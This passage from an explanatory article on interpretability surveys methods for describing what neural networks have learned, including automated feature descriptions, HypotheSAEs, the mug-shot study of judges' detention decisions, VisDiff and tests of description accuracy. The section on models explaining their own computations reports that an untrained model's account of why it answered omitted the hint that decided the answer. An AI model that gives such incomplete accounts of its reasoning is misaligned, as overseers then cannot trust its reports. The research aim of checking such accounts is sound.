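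Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original description of each feature with up to four revised ones. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These shares are weaker evidence that revision helps than examples like the French feature are, because a random ranking of four revised descriptions and one original would put a revised one first 80% of the time.

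*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The agent tests all three parts of the description and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds. It can also put any token from the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and measure the feature's activation, so it is not limited to the texts in a collection.

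On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% for its descriptions of inputs, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. For descriptions of outputs, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. DAFI had an advantage in the second comparison because it receives its scores after each round and returns its best attempt, while TokenChange makes only one attempt. DAFI also used about 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with fewer than 5,000 for TokenChange. At DAFI's rate, describing the 16,000 features of a single layer would take about 12 billion tokens, so an agent of this kind makes most sense for the few features that affect a prediction most.

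Liu and colleagues also examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of these features. Most of the differing pairs were clearly connected, such as tourism and its destinations, but some were not. For example, one feature responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The exact share depends on how close two meanings must be to count as the same. Liu and colleagues counted construction materials and "mortar" as the same meaning, but legal citations and "statutes" as different meanings. Even so, a description of a feature's inputs is often a poor guide to its effect.

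### Models trained to describe their own features

An agent has to investigate each feature from scratch, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers to describe a feature immediately. The features came from Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders that convert the activity after each layer into about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of values in the original activity. The explainer receives a prompt that asks what activates the feature, with the feature's direction in place of a word. It learns to reproduce the feature's existing description in Neuronpedia, a public database.

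The researchers tried several models as explainers, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B itself. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how closely the explainers' descriptions of 1,550 held-out features matched the existing descriptions in meaning. The second is for descriptions of the model's whole activity at one word, which the explainers had not trained on. It measures how well those descriptions predicted where similar activity occurs.

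| Explainer | Match with existing descriptions | Prediction for whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

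Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because it explains itself better than a different or much larger model can. But explanations from two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and the Instruct version, matched the existing descriptions just as well as the model's own. An explainer apparently benefits from representing things in nearly the same way as the model it explains, and Li and colleagues also found that explainers with more similar internal activity did better. Results from the 70B model support this. It scored only 63.9 at first, and improved only after the researchers began its training with a step that translated the smaller model's activity into its own.

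Training a model to explain its own features also takes little data. With 1,024 examples per layer, less than 1% of the total, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. A researcher could therefore describe a small sample of features by a slow, careful method, then train an explainer on those descriptions to describe the rest. However, the explainer inherits the faults of the descriptions it learns from. In this experiment, the descriptions covered only the inputs that activate a feature, so the explainer learned nothing about the feature's effects on outputs.

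Another experiment comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether and how Qwen3 8B's answer would change without it. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama 3.1 8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3 8B was right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half. An untrained model's account of its own reasons may leave out a cue that decided its answer. Li and colleagues advise checking even a trained model's account against experiments when much depends on it.

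### Using the same tool to find patterns in texts

A sparse autoencoder can also help to find patterns in a collection of texts, without any classifier to explain. In 2025, Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced a method for this called HypotheSAEs. It starts from texts with a known outcome, such as news headlines and the number of clicks each received, and works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses each embedding as a few active features.
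2. A regression selects a small set of features that together predict the outcome.
3. An explainer sees texts that strongly activate a selected feature and texts that do not activate it, and describes the difference.
4. A language model labels held-out texts according to whether the description applies, and the researcher checks whether these labels predict the outcome.

The second step uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. If Z holds the activation of every feature in every text and y holds the outcomes, it finds the weights

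β̂ = argmin_β ℓ(y, Zβ) + λ Σ_m |β_m|

where ℓ measures the prediction error. The second term works like the sparsity condition in the autoencoder. It charges for every feature in use, so a feature that adds little to the prediction drops out.

The fourth step guards against mistakes in the other three because it uses only the sentence and the outcomes. A feature's activations may be unreliable, or the explainer may misread the examples, but if the resulting sentence is wrong, its labels should not predict the outcomes.

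Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o as the explainer and applied the method to news headlines, restaurant reviews, speeches in the US Congress, Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills. They found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock received more clicks and that reviews mentioning food safety gave lower ratings. Peng and colleagues report that the method produced more statistically significant descriptions than prompting a language model directly, topic models, counts of short phrases, or the same procedure without an autoencoder. People also rated its descriptions as more helpful. Movva is a joint lead author of both papers, so an outside test is useful.

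In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) compared HypotheSAEs with direct prompting on pairs of collections built from summaries of bills. Each pair differed in six known subjects, three of which counted as correct answers, and each method proposed three descriptions. HypotheSAEs scored 0.56 and direct prompting scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement in meaning. HypotheSAEs could hardly have scored much higher, since it had no information about which three differences the researchers wanted.

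Like the methods for comparing groups of texts, HypotheSAEs can describe a classifier if the outcome is the classifier's own output. Peng and colleagues propose using it this way on language models' decisions, for example to find which details of an application affect a hiring recommendation.

### Allowing for what the researcher already knows

A description can pass the check on held-out texts and still be of little interest. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which mentions of national parks predicted a politician's party. Public land and the parties are both unevenly distributed across the states, so the pattern need not reflect any disagreement about parks. To remove such patterns, Xu and colleagues extended HypotheSAEs to let a researcher specify *covariates*, which are known characteristics such as a speaker's state or the topic of a speech. The researcher can then look for differences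 among texts that share those characteristics.

Their first method subtracts group averages. Suppose that 30% of speeches by western politicians and 5% of speeches by others mention national parks, and that these shares are the same for both parties. If one party holds most of the western seats, a feature for national parks predicts party across the whole collection. The method subtracts each region's average activation from the activation of every speech in that region, and does the same with party. Within each region the feature has no relation to party, so LASSO no longer selects it. The method also gives more weight to texts from small groups so that large groups do not dominate the result.

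Subtracting averages does not help if a pattern points in opposite directions in different groups. A subject might be typical of one party before 2011 and of the other afterwards, so the two effects cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues multiply each feature by the covariate and give LASSO these products as additional features, so a feature can have a different weight in each period.

They tested both methods on collections of bill summaries with known differences. The table shows agreement in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct answers concern social policy in the first two columns and change direction in 2011 in the last.

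| Method | Social policy as common as other subjects | Social policy rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Group averages with extra weight for small groups | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Separate weights by group | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Explainer sees randomly grouped texts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Explainer sees texts chosen with the correct answers | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

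When the relevant texts were rare, the original method did little better than showing the explainer random texts. Each extension solved the problem it was designed for but failed on the other, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether a reversal is likely. Putting the covariates in a language model's prompt worked much less well than either extension on its own problem.

There is less evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues used speeches from Congress and transcripts of mathematics lessons, and had two experts rate the descriptions for each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the five descriptions that only the extended method found averaged 3.10 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for the five that only the original method found.

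Neither extension can identify which covariates matter. In the pneumonia project, for example, a researcher would first have had to suspect that treatment caused the asthma pattern.

### Finding unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some large comparisons. Peng and colleagues summarize two from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognizing whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activity directly. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including asking a language model, beat the autoencoder. Prompting and further training also beat it at *steering*, which means making a model write about a chosen concept. A research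 team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority after similar results.

Peng and colleagues argue that these tests measure the wrong ability. In each test, the researcher starts with a named concept to detect or produce. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage in detection because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activity, and in steering because language models are already trained to follow instructions. A researcher who doesn't know which concept to ask about can't put it in a prompt, but an autoencoder can supply a list of candidates, and the researcher can select those that predict the outcome.

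Their second argument is that an unreliable feature directly harms a detector, but in a search for unknown concepts it only has to suggest the right description, which the researcher can test on new texts. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer in advance, so it can still be a familiar idea. Surprise, for example, is familiar, but not everyone would have guessed that it predicts clicks.

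The second argument is persuasive for false descriptions, but it doesn't cover missing ones. If the autoencoder has no feature for a pattern, the search will not find it, and no test on held-out texts will reveal the gap. This is a concern for unintuitive patterns, since a pattern that is rare in the autoencoder's training texts may never get its own feature.

There is also some evidence that autoencoders can help with known concepts. Dugan and colleagues trained logistic regression to recognize machine-written text using autoencoder features from the original Gemma 2 2B, before any training as a detector. On a large collection of unfamiliar texts, it reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the network specially trained as a detector, and the gap was wider on two other collections. However, they did not compare it with logistic regression on Gemma's raw activity, the kind of simple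 method that autoencoders failed to beat in the earlier tests.

Part of the problem with steering seems to be the choice of features. When Liu and colleagues used DAFI's descriptions of inputs and outputs to choose which features to steer with, their overall steering score was 23% higher than when they used all the features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge such results and do not claim that autoencoders are useless for known concepts.

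## Describing what an image model has picked up

A single pixel, unlike the word "Chicago", has no meaning of its own. Two portraits may also differ in age, hair, expression, lighting and the angle of the head, and most of these differences have nothing to do with a model's prediction. Someone therefore has to isolate the relevant difference before anyone can name it.

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) develops a careful method for describing what an image model has picked up. In the study, people, rather than a language model, named the patterns, but each step has a counterpart in the newer automatic methods.

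### A network that predicts whom judges jail

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected court records and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for 2017 to 2020. They trained a neural network on 22,696 cases to predict from the photograph alone whether the judge had jailed the defendant, and tested it on 9,604 others. They set aside another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, and the main findings held for those cases too.

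Judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants in the test cases. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants the network rated most likely to be jailed than for the quarter it rated least likely. The rate differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Still, the photograph leaves most of the decision unexplained. The network ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 78.0%.

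These are predictions about judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan reject the idea that a face shows who will commit a crime, which they call long-discredited phrenology.

The researchers also checked whether the network had only picked up what people already know. People rated the faces for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, which earlier research had linked to how people judge others. Together with age, sex, race, skin tone and people's own guesses about the judge's decision, these ratings explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for all of them barely weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions. People shown two real mug shots, matched for sex, race and approximate age, picked the jailed defendant only 51.4% of the time.

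### Changing a face to change the prediction

A common way to explain an image model is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels with the most influence on the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that estimates age. Age shows in nearly every part of a face, so the map highlighted nearly everything. Even a more selective map wouldn't show how changing a feature would affect the prediction. If a map for a cat detector highlights the whiskers, a reader can't tell whether longer whiskers would make the detector more or less likely to identify a cat.

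Ludwig and Mullainathan made counterfactual images instead. For any image, one can calculate which small change to the pixels raises the prediction fastest. But most combinations of pixels are not faces, so making such changes repeatedly soon produces an image that no longer looks like a person. To avoid this, they trained a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of competing networks. One produces images from lists of numbers, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real mug shots. As both improve, the first learns to produce convincing faces.

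The researchers could then adjust the list of numbers instead of the pixels. In simplified form, each step is

z → z + η ∇_z m(G(z))

Here z is the list, G(z) is the face it produces, and m is the predicted chance of jail. ∇_z is the direction in which changing z raises the prediction fastest, and η is a small step size. Subtracting the second term lowers the prediction. In one example, the faces at the two ends of the process were similar but had predicted chances of 13% and 41%.

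This *morphing* can only reveal differences that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to vary some aspect of a face, the morphs won't show it, even if the prediction depends on it.

In a trial run, the researchers morphed faces by predicted age without telling participants what differed. After practice with feedback, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

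### Having strangers name the difference

In the real task, 54 participants each looked at 50 pairs of faces morphed to differ in their predicted chance of jail. They guessed which of the two a judge would be more likely to jail, earned money for correct answers, and saw the right answer after each pair. They began slightly above chance and were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. Most had therefore learned something about the difference before they had to describe it.

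The participants then described what they had seen. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the answers into categories. Nearly 40% of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

Next, the researchers had 343 other people rate real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted chances of jail, and judges did jail them less often. Detention rates for the best- and worst-groomed quarters differed by 5.5 percentage points.

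Grooming explained only a small part of the predictions, so Ludwig and Mullainathan looked for a second feature while holding the first one fixed. They could not have people rate every intermediate face, because a morph takes hundreds of steps. A network that estimated grooming would make errors, and these would accumulate along the way. They therefore built a new training set in which they matched each jailed defendant with a released one whose grooming was similar. Grooming is no help in telling such pairs apart, so a network trained on them has to rely on something else. (They matched skin tone in the same way.)

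Another 52 participants looked at morphs based on the new network. About 22% mentioned how wide or full the face was, a trait the researchers call being "heavy-faced". Ratings of real photographs again confirmed the pattern. Judges jailed the most heavy-faced quarter of defendants 7 percentage points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter.

Even people who work in the courts seemed unaware of either feature. When the researchers asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what sways judges, the only aspect of appearance the staff mentioned was race. The staff predicted judges' decisions from photographs about as well as the network did. Combining their guesses with the network's predictions explained about twice as much as either did alone, so the two apparently relied on different things. The comparison covers only 360 guesses.

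The two new features and all the known ones together explained 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest could include other features people could name, patterns they couldn't, and error.

### The Rorschach problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that morphed faces could work like a Rorschach test, in which a person's description of an ink blot reveals more about the person than about the blot. A researcher who looks at two faces and says they differ in grooming may be projecting a story onto them, and another researcher might project a different one.

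This is why they did not interpret the morphs themselves. An answer that strangers reach separately is unlikely to be one person's invention. The answer also did not depend much on which faces people saw. Among participants who had seen mostly different pairs from someone who named grooming, 31% named it too, compared with 35% of all participants in that comparison.

Agreement among participants doesn't prove that the difference they described is real, because people share stereotypes. Many might expect judges to jail scruffy defendants and so see scruffiness in any pair of faces. The separate ratings are a better check, because the raters saw real photographs and took no part in the guessing task. If participants had only imagined the difference, the ratings should have been unrelated to the network's predictions.

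The network could still be responding to something that tends to accompany grooming, such as photo quality. The name "heavy-faced" may also cover more than the network learned. Ratings of heavy-facedness helped predict judges' decisions even after the researchers accounted for the network's prediction, so the description is partly about those decisions and not only about the network.

Ludwig and Mullainathan did not establish that looking well-groomed or heavy-faced affects how judges treat a defendant, and they place that question outside the scope of their article. A well-groomed defendant may also have a better lawyer or relatives in the courtroom, and the judge may be responding to those. The researchers found that the two features did not seem to be just stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which ordinary people acted as judges and saw criminal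 records paired with randomly morphed faces. Participants were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the morphing was random, this is good evidence that the faces affected the participants' decisions, but the participants were not judges and the decisions sent nobody to jail.

### Experts as interpreters of medical images

Few online workers could name a change in an X-ray, though they can recognize grooming. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) generated counterfactual chest X-rays for three heart and lung conditions and relied on hospital radiologists to identify what had changed.

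In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the interpreters are a panel of experts from several disciplines. The workflow has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, to check that the images contain any signal about the outcome.
2. Train an image generator under the guidance of that classifier.
3. Automatically find the visual attributes to which the classifier is most sensitive, and make versions of each image with one attribute increased or decreased.
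4. Show these versions to the panel, whose members propose mechanisms for later research to test.

Guiding the generator with the classifier should make it less likely to omit something the classifier uses. Changing one attribute at a time also means the viewer doesn't have to separate several. The panel has to consider social as well as biological explanations, because an attribute that predicts a disease may reflect who gets treated, as in the asthma case.

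Experts can also read their own stories into images, and a panel that discusses the images together produces one interpretation, not several independent ones. Both this workflow and the one in *CheXplaining in Style* would therefore benefit from Ludwig and Mullainathan's last step, in which other people rate real images for the feature.

### Comparing two sets of photographs automatically

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, gave the naming to a language model. Their system, VisDiff, applies the propose-and-check method for collections of text to photographs. One model writes a caption for each of 20 images from either set, and GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. The system repeats this with other samples. Then CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same list of numbers, measures how well each proposal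 *y* fits every image *x* in both sets:

v(x, y) = (e_x · e_y) / (‖e_x‖ ‖e_y‖)

Here e_x and e_y are the lists for the image and the proposal, and v is higher when they point in similar directions. VisDiff ranks a proposal by how often a random image from the first set fits it better than a random image from the second.

Participants in the mug shot study had to learn to tell the images apart before they named any differences, whereas in VisDiff GPT-4 names possible differences first and CLIP then checks them. VisDiff also differs in using real photographs. These vary in many irrelevant ways, so it relies on a large number of images to average out that variation.

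To test the system, Dunlap and colleagues assembled pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 graded VisDiff's descriptions of those differences, giving half credit for partial matches. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, VisDiff's first description scored 61%, and the best of its first five scored 80%. When the researchers swapped images between the sets so that they overlapped considerably, the score for the first description fell from 63% to 49%. Such overlap is normal in practice, since a classifier's mistakes rarely all have one thing in common.

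On the hardest pairs, giving GPT-4 captions worked slightly better than showing all the photographs in one grid to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. But a caption includes only what its writer thinks to mention. Captions of mug shots might note a beard but would probably not mention how full a face is. If so, GPT-4 could not propose "heavy-faced".

VisDiff can describe a classifier's weaknesses by comparing the images the classifier gets wrong with those it gets right. For two versions of ResNet, a widely used image classifier, one of the top descriptions of the errors was "people interacting with objects". Dunlap and colleagues checked this with a separate program that detects people. The smaller version was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without, and the larger was right on 68.8% and 72.3%. The description therefore fits the errors, though the effect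 is small. This is also only an association, because a person in the picture may hide part of the object or make it look smaller.

Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff to compare ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a later collection meant to match it. Models trained on ImageNet do 11% to 14% worse on the later collection, for reasons that have remained unclear. VisDiff's top description of the newer images was "photos taken from Instagram". This is plausible, since some of them date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain the drop in accuracy, but they did not test the hypothesis, for example by removing such photographs.

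### Translating a classifier's features into words

VisDiff compares images without examining the classifier's internal activity. *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) introduces TExplain, a method that starts from that activity. TExplain trains a small translator network to convert the activity into a form a language model can take as input. The translator learns from about 14 million captioned images, while the classifier and the language model stay unchanged. For each new image, the language model then writes 1,000 sentences, and TExplain keeps the most frequent words.

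In one test, Taghanaki and colleagues added red apples to every cat picture in a classifier's training data but to none of the dog pictures. "Apple" then appeared among TExplain's frequent words for cats but not for dogs, even when the researchers added apples to the dog pictures in the test set. They take this as evidence that TExplain's words reflect what the classifier learned and not just what is in the picture.

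The result for dogs is odd, however. A classifier that treats apples as a sign of a cat has to detect them in any picture, so one would expect "apple" to appear for dogs too. Perhaps the words mostly reflect the class that the classifier assigns and the things that usually accompany it. The captions may also influence the words. "Water" was more frequent than "fish" for pictures of fish, but captions for such pictures often mention water, whatever a classifier relies on.

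Better evidence comes from using the words to repair a classifier. In a dataset where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, classifiers tend to fail on birds in the less common setting. Taghanaki and colleagues took the 29% of training images whose most frequent word was not "bird", masked the area that matched the word, and trained the classifier further on these images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. Masking the same share of images chosen at random raised it to 82.3%, so roughly four of the ten points did not depend on using TExplain to select the images. These figures average only three runs, and the original classifier's accuracy varied widely between them.

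### When counterfactual images help a language model

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Microsoft Research, 2026) tested whether a language model benefits from counterfactual images as people do. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from image models. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature, usually along with others that do not, and asked for a short description of the feature. GPT-4.1 then used the description to predict which held-out images activate the feature. The table gives the average F1 scores in percent for different comparison images. Random guessing would score about 50.

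| Comparison images | Artificial faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images without the feature | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (better of two methods) | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactuals gave the best result for faces, but for tissue and satellite images they were worse than no comparison. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feature involved. A generator can remove glasses from a face without changing the rest, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, the advantage was small and depended on the explainer model. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller model, random images scored 66.9 and counterfactuals 64.7.

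Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest also using their procedure on satellite and medical images. These results are a reason for caution, although they come from a language model and a different way of generating images, and people might do better.

Similar real images did badly on all three datasets. They probably still differed from the originals in several ways, which is the problem that led Ludwig and Mullainathan to generate faces.

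The choice of images that do activate the feature also matters. Strongly activating images worked best for the artificial faces, but a wider range worked best for tissue and satellite images. One tissue feature seemed to respond to weak staining, yet the images that activated it most were empty slides. An explainer given only those might have described the feature as "blank image". Showing more images helped on every dataset. For faces, the score rose from 48.2 with one example to 60.9 with 24.

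Most of these scores are modest, which could be due to either the descriptions or the features. Meissen and colleagues therefore repeated the test on faces, using directions they had trained to match known attributes. The attributes' true names scored 88.2, while GPT-4.1's descriptions scored 85.2 with random comparison images and 87.5 with counterfactuals. So when a visual feature has a name, GPT-4.1 can describe it almost as well as the name does. The lower scores for the autoencoders' features suggest that many of them have no equally simple name.

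## Testing whether a description matches the pattern

GPT-4.1's scores for faces and tissue samples measure how well a description predicts which images activate a feature. A description can do well on that test and still be wrong about what the model responds to. Stronger tests change something and compare the result with what the description implies. From weakest to strongest, the tests are:

1. Prediction: can someone who has only the description tell which inputs contain the pattern?
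2. Changing the input: if the described property changes and everything else stays the same, does the model's output change?
3. Changing the feature: if a researcher alters the feature inside the model, does the output change as described?

In a logistic regression model of pneumonia, changing the input and changing the feature are the same test, because the entry for asthma is both an input and a feature, but in a neural network they are separate tests.

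### Predicting where the pattern is present

Steven Bills and colleagues, who described the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, graded each description with a *simulation score*. GPT-4 read the description and a text, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[ Σ_t (a_t − ā)² × Σ_t (s_t − s̄)² ]

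Here a_t is the true activation at token t, s_t is the estimate, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Feldhus and Kopf object that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns.

A cheaper test asks only whether the feature is active on a text. EleutherAI, a research group, published a method of this kind in 2024 and estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost $125, compared with $4,700 for simulation. The method treats the description as a classifier, so one can count its errors. Suppose that a researcher tests a description on 1,000 texts:

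| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Description does not fit | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of texts fitting the description on which the feature is active, here 60/150 = 0.40. *Recall* is the share of texts activating the feature that the description fits, here 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

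F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48

Accuracy, the share of all texts that the description classifies correctly, is (60 + 810)/1,000 = 0.87. The description "never active" would have a higher accuracy, 0.90. For a rare feature, accuracy mostly measures how often the feature is inactive.

Precision also depends on the mix of texts. If the researcher tests the same description on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, it should fit about 60 active texts and 10 inactive ones. Recall is still 0.60, but precision rises to 60/70, or 0.86, and F1 to 0.71. Many published tests use balanced samples, so readers can learn little from their scores about how often a description would be wrong on ordinary text.

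Low precision and low recall call for different corrections. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall because it misses every "won't stop".

### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

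An early warning about simulation scores came from Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 such neurons, more than the 1,000 or so that Feldhus and Kopf report, but still under 1% of the total.)

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and left out the rest. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

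Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information. But the neurons stayed inactive on more than a third of the examples that should have activated them, and half of what activated them didn't fit the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

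Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. All of them had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Even so, a higher simulation score did not help identify the most accurate of these top-rated descriptions.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a nearly perfect simulation score. The score used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five texts all contain "2000", so the description is right about them. Only a random text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A test that starts from the description would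 include "2001" in about half of its examples and give a precision of 0.50.

Vague wording can make a description's precision and recall impossible to determine. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That description could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, and the score depends on which reading the tester chooses.

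### Changing the described property

Even perfect precision and recall don't prove that the model responds to the described property, because another property may always occur with it. Suppose an explainer claims that the hotel-review classifier responds to a hotel's full name, such as "the Lakeview Chicago". The claim might predict the classifier's outputs well even if the classifier responds only to the city, because many full names include it.

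Two small edits can separate the possibilities. Shortening the name to "the Lakeview" removes the city and keeps the brand, while writing "my hotel in Chicago" removes the brand and keeps the city. If only the first edit makes the classifier less likely to answer "fake", then the classifier responds to the word "Chicago" and the explainer is wrong. Over n reviews, the average effect of an edit is

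(1/n) Σ_i [ m(x_i) − m(x_i′) ]

where m(x_i) is the predicted probability that review i is fake and m(x_i′) is the prediction for the edited copy. Almost any edit shifts the output a little, so the researcher also needs the effect of an irrelevant one, such as changing "Monday" to "Tuesday".

It is hard to change the property and nothing else. Swapping a city's name takes one word, but making a review sound less certain means rewriting it. Dugan and colleagues found that rewrites by a language model also altered features that were supposed to stay the same. Adding the property to some texts and removing it from others helps, because the two kinds of edit are less likely to have the same side effects.

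Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use such changes to test features that supposedly represent reasoning. They insert tokens into other texts and have a language model write counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list activated a "reasoning" feature, the feature would be responding to a word that usually accompanies reasoning. Because the word and the reasoning usually appear together in ordinary text, a prediction test could easily miss the difference. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for expecting this problem. The sparsity condition can favour the words that signal reasoning because they stay the same, while the reasoning itself varies a great deal from one text to the next.

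### Changing the feature inside the model

Editing the input can show that a model depends on a property, but not which internal feature represents it. The model may compute the property elsewhere, and its later layers may not use the feature that someone has described. To test whether they use it, a researcher has to alter the feature itself.

Huang and colleagues did this with an *interchange intervention*, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

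1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that affects this task.

The score is the percentage of such pairs that give the expected answer. The researchers used only tasks that the model solved perfectly without intervention. They replaced groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places.

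Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks, and better only for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for about 80% of the effect, so choosing by description mostly missed the neurons responsible for it.

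Failing this test is less conclusive than passing it. Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer. If hundreds of neurons together represent a year, replacing one may not change the answer even if its description is correct.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified features in their output test, but weak amplification leaves the text unchanged and strong amplification turns it into nonsense. They therefore chose strengths that shifted the model's next-token probabilities by fixed amounts, which made features easier to compare. Amplification shows what a feature can do at unusually high strength, so it is further from the model's normal operation than an interchange intervention, which uses activations that occur on real inputs.

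### Four measures of the same description

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine several of these tests, because a description can pass one and fail another.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare their activations with those of random real texts | The description is wrong or too imprecise |
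| Responsiveness | A language model rates real texts for the described concept, and the researchers compare activations with and without it | The feature is not much more active when the concept is present |
| Purity | The researchers rank the same rated texts by activation and measure how consistently the concept appears near the top | The feature also responds to other things |
| Steering effect | The researchers alter the feature and count how often the model writes about the concept | The feature does not promote the concept |

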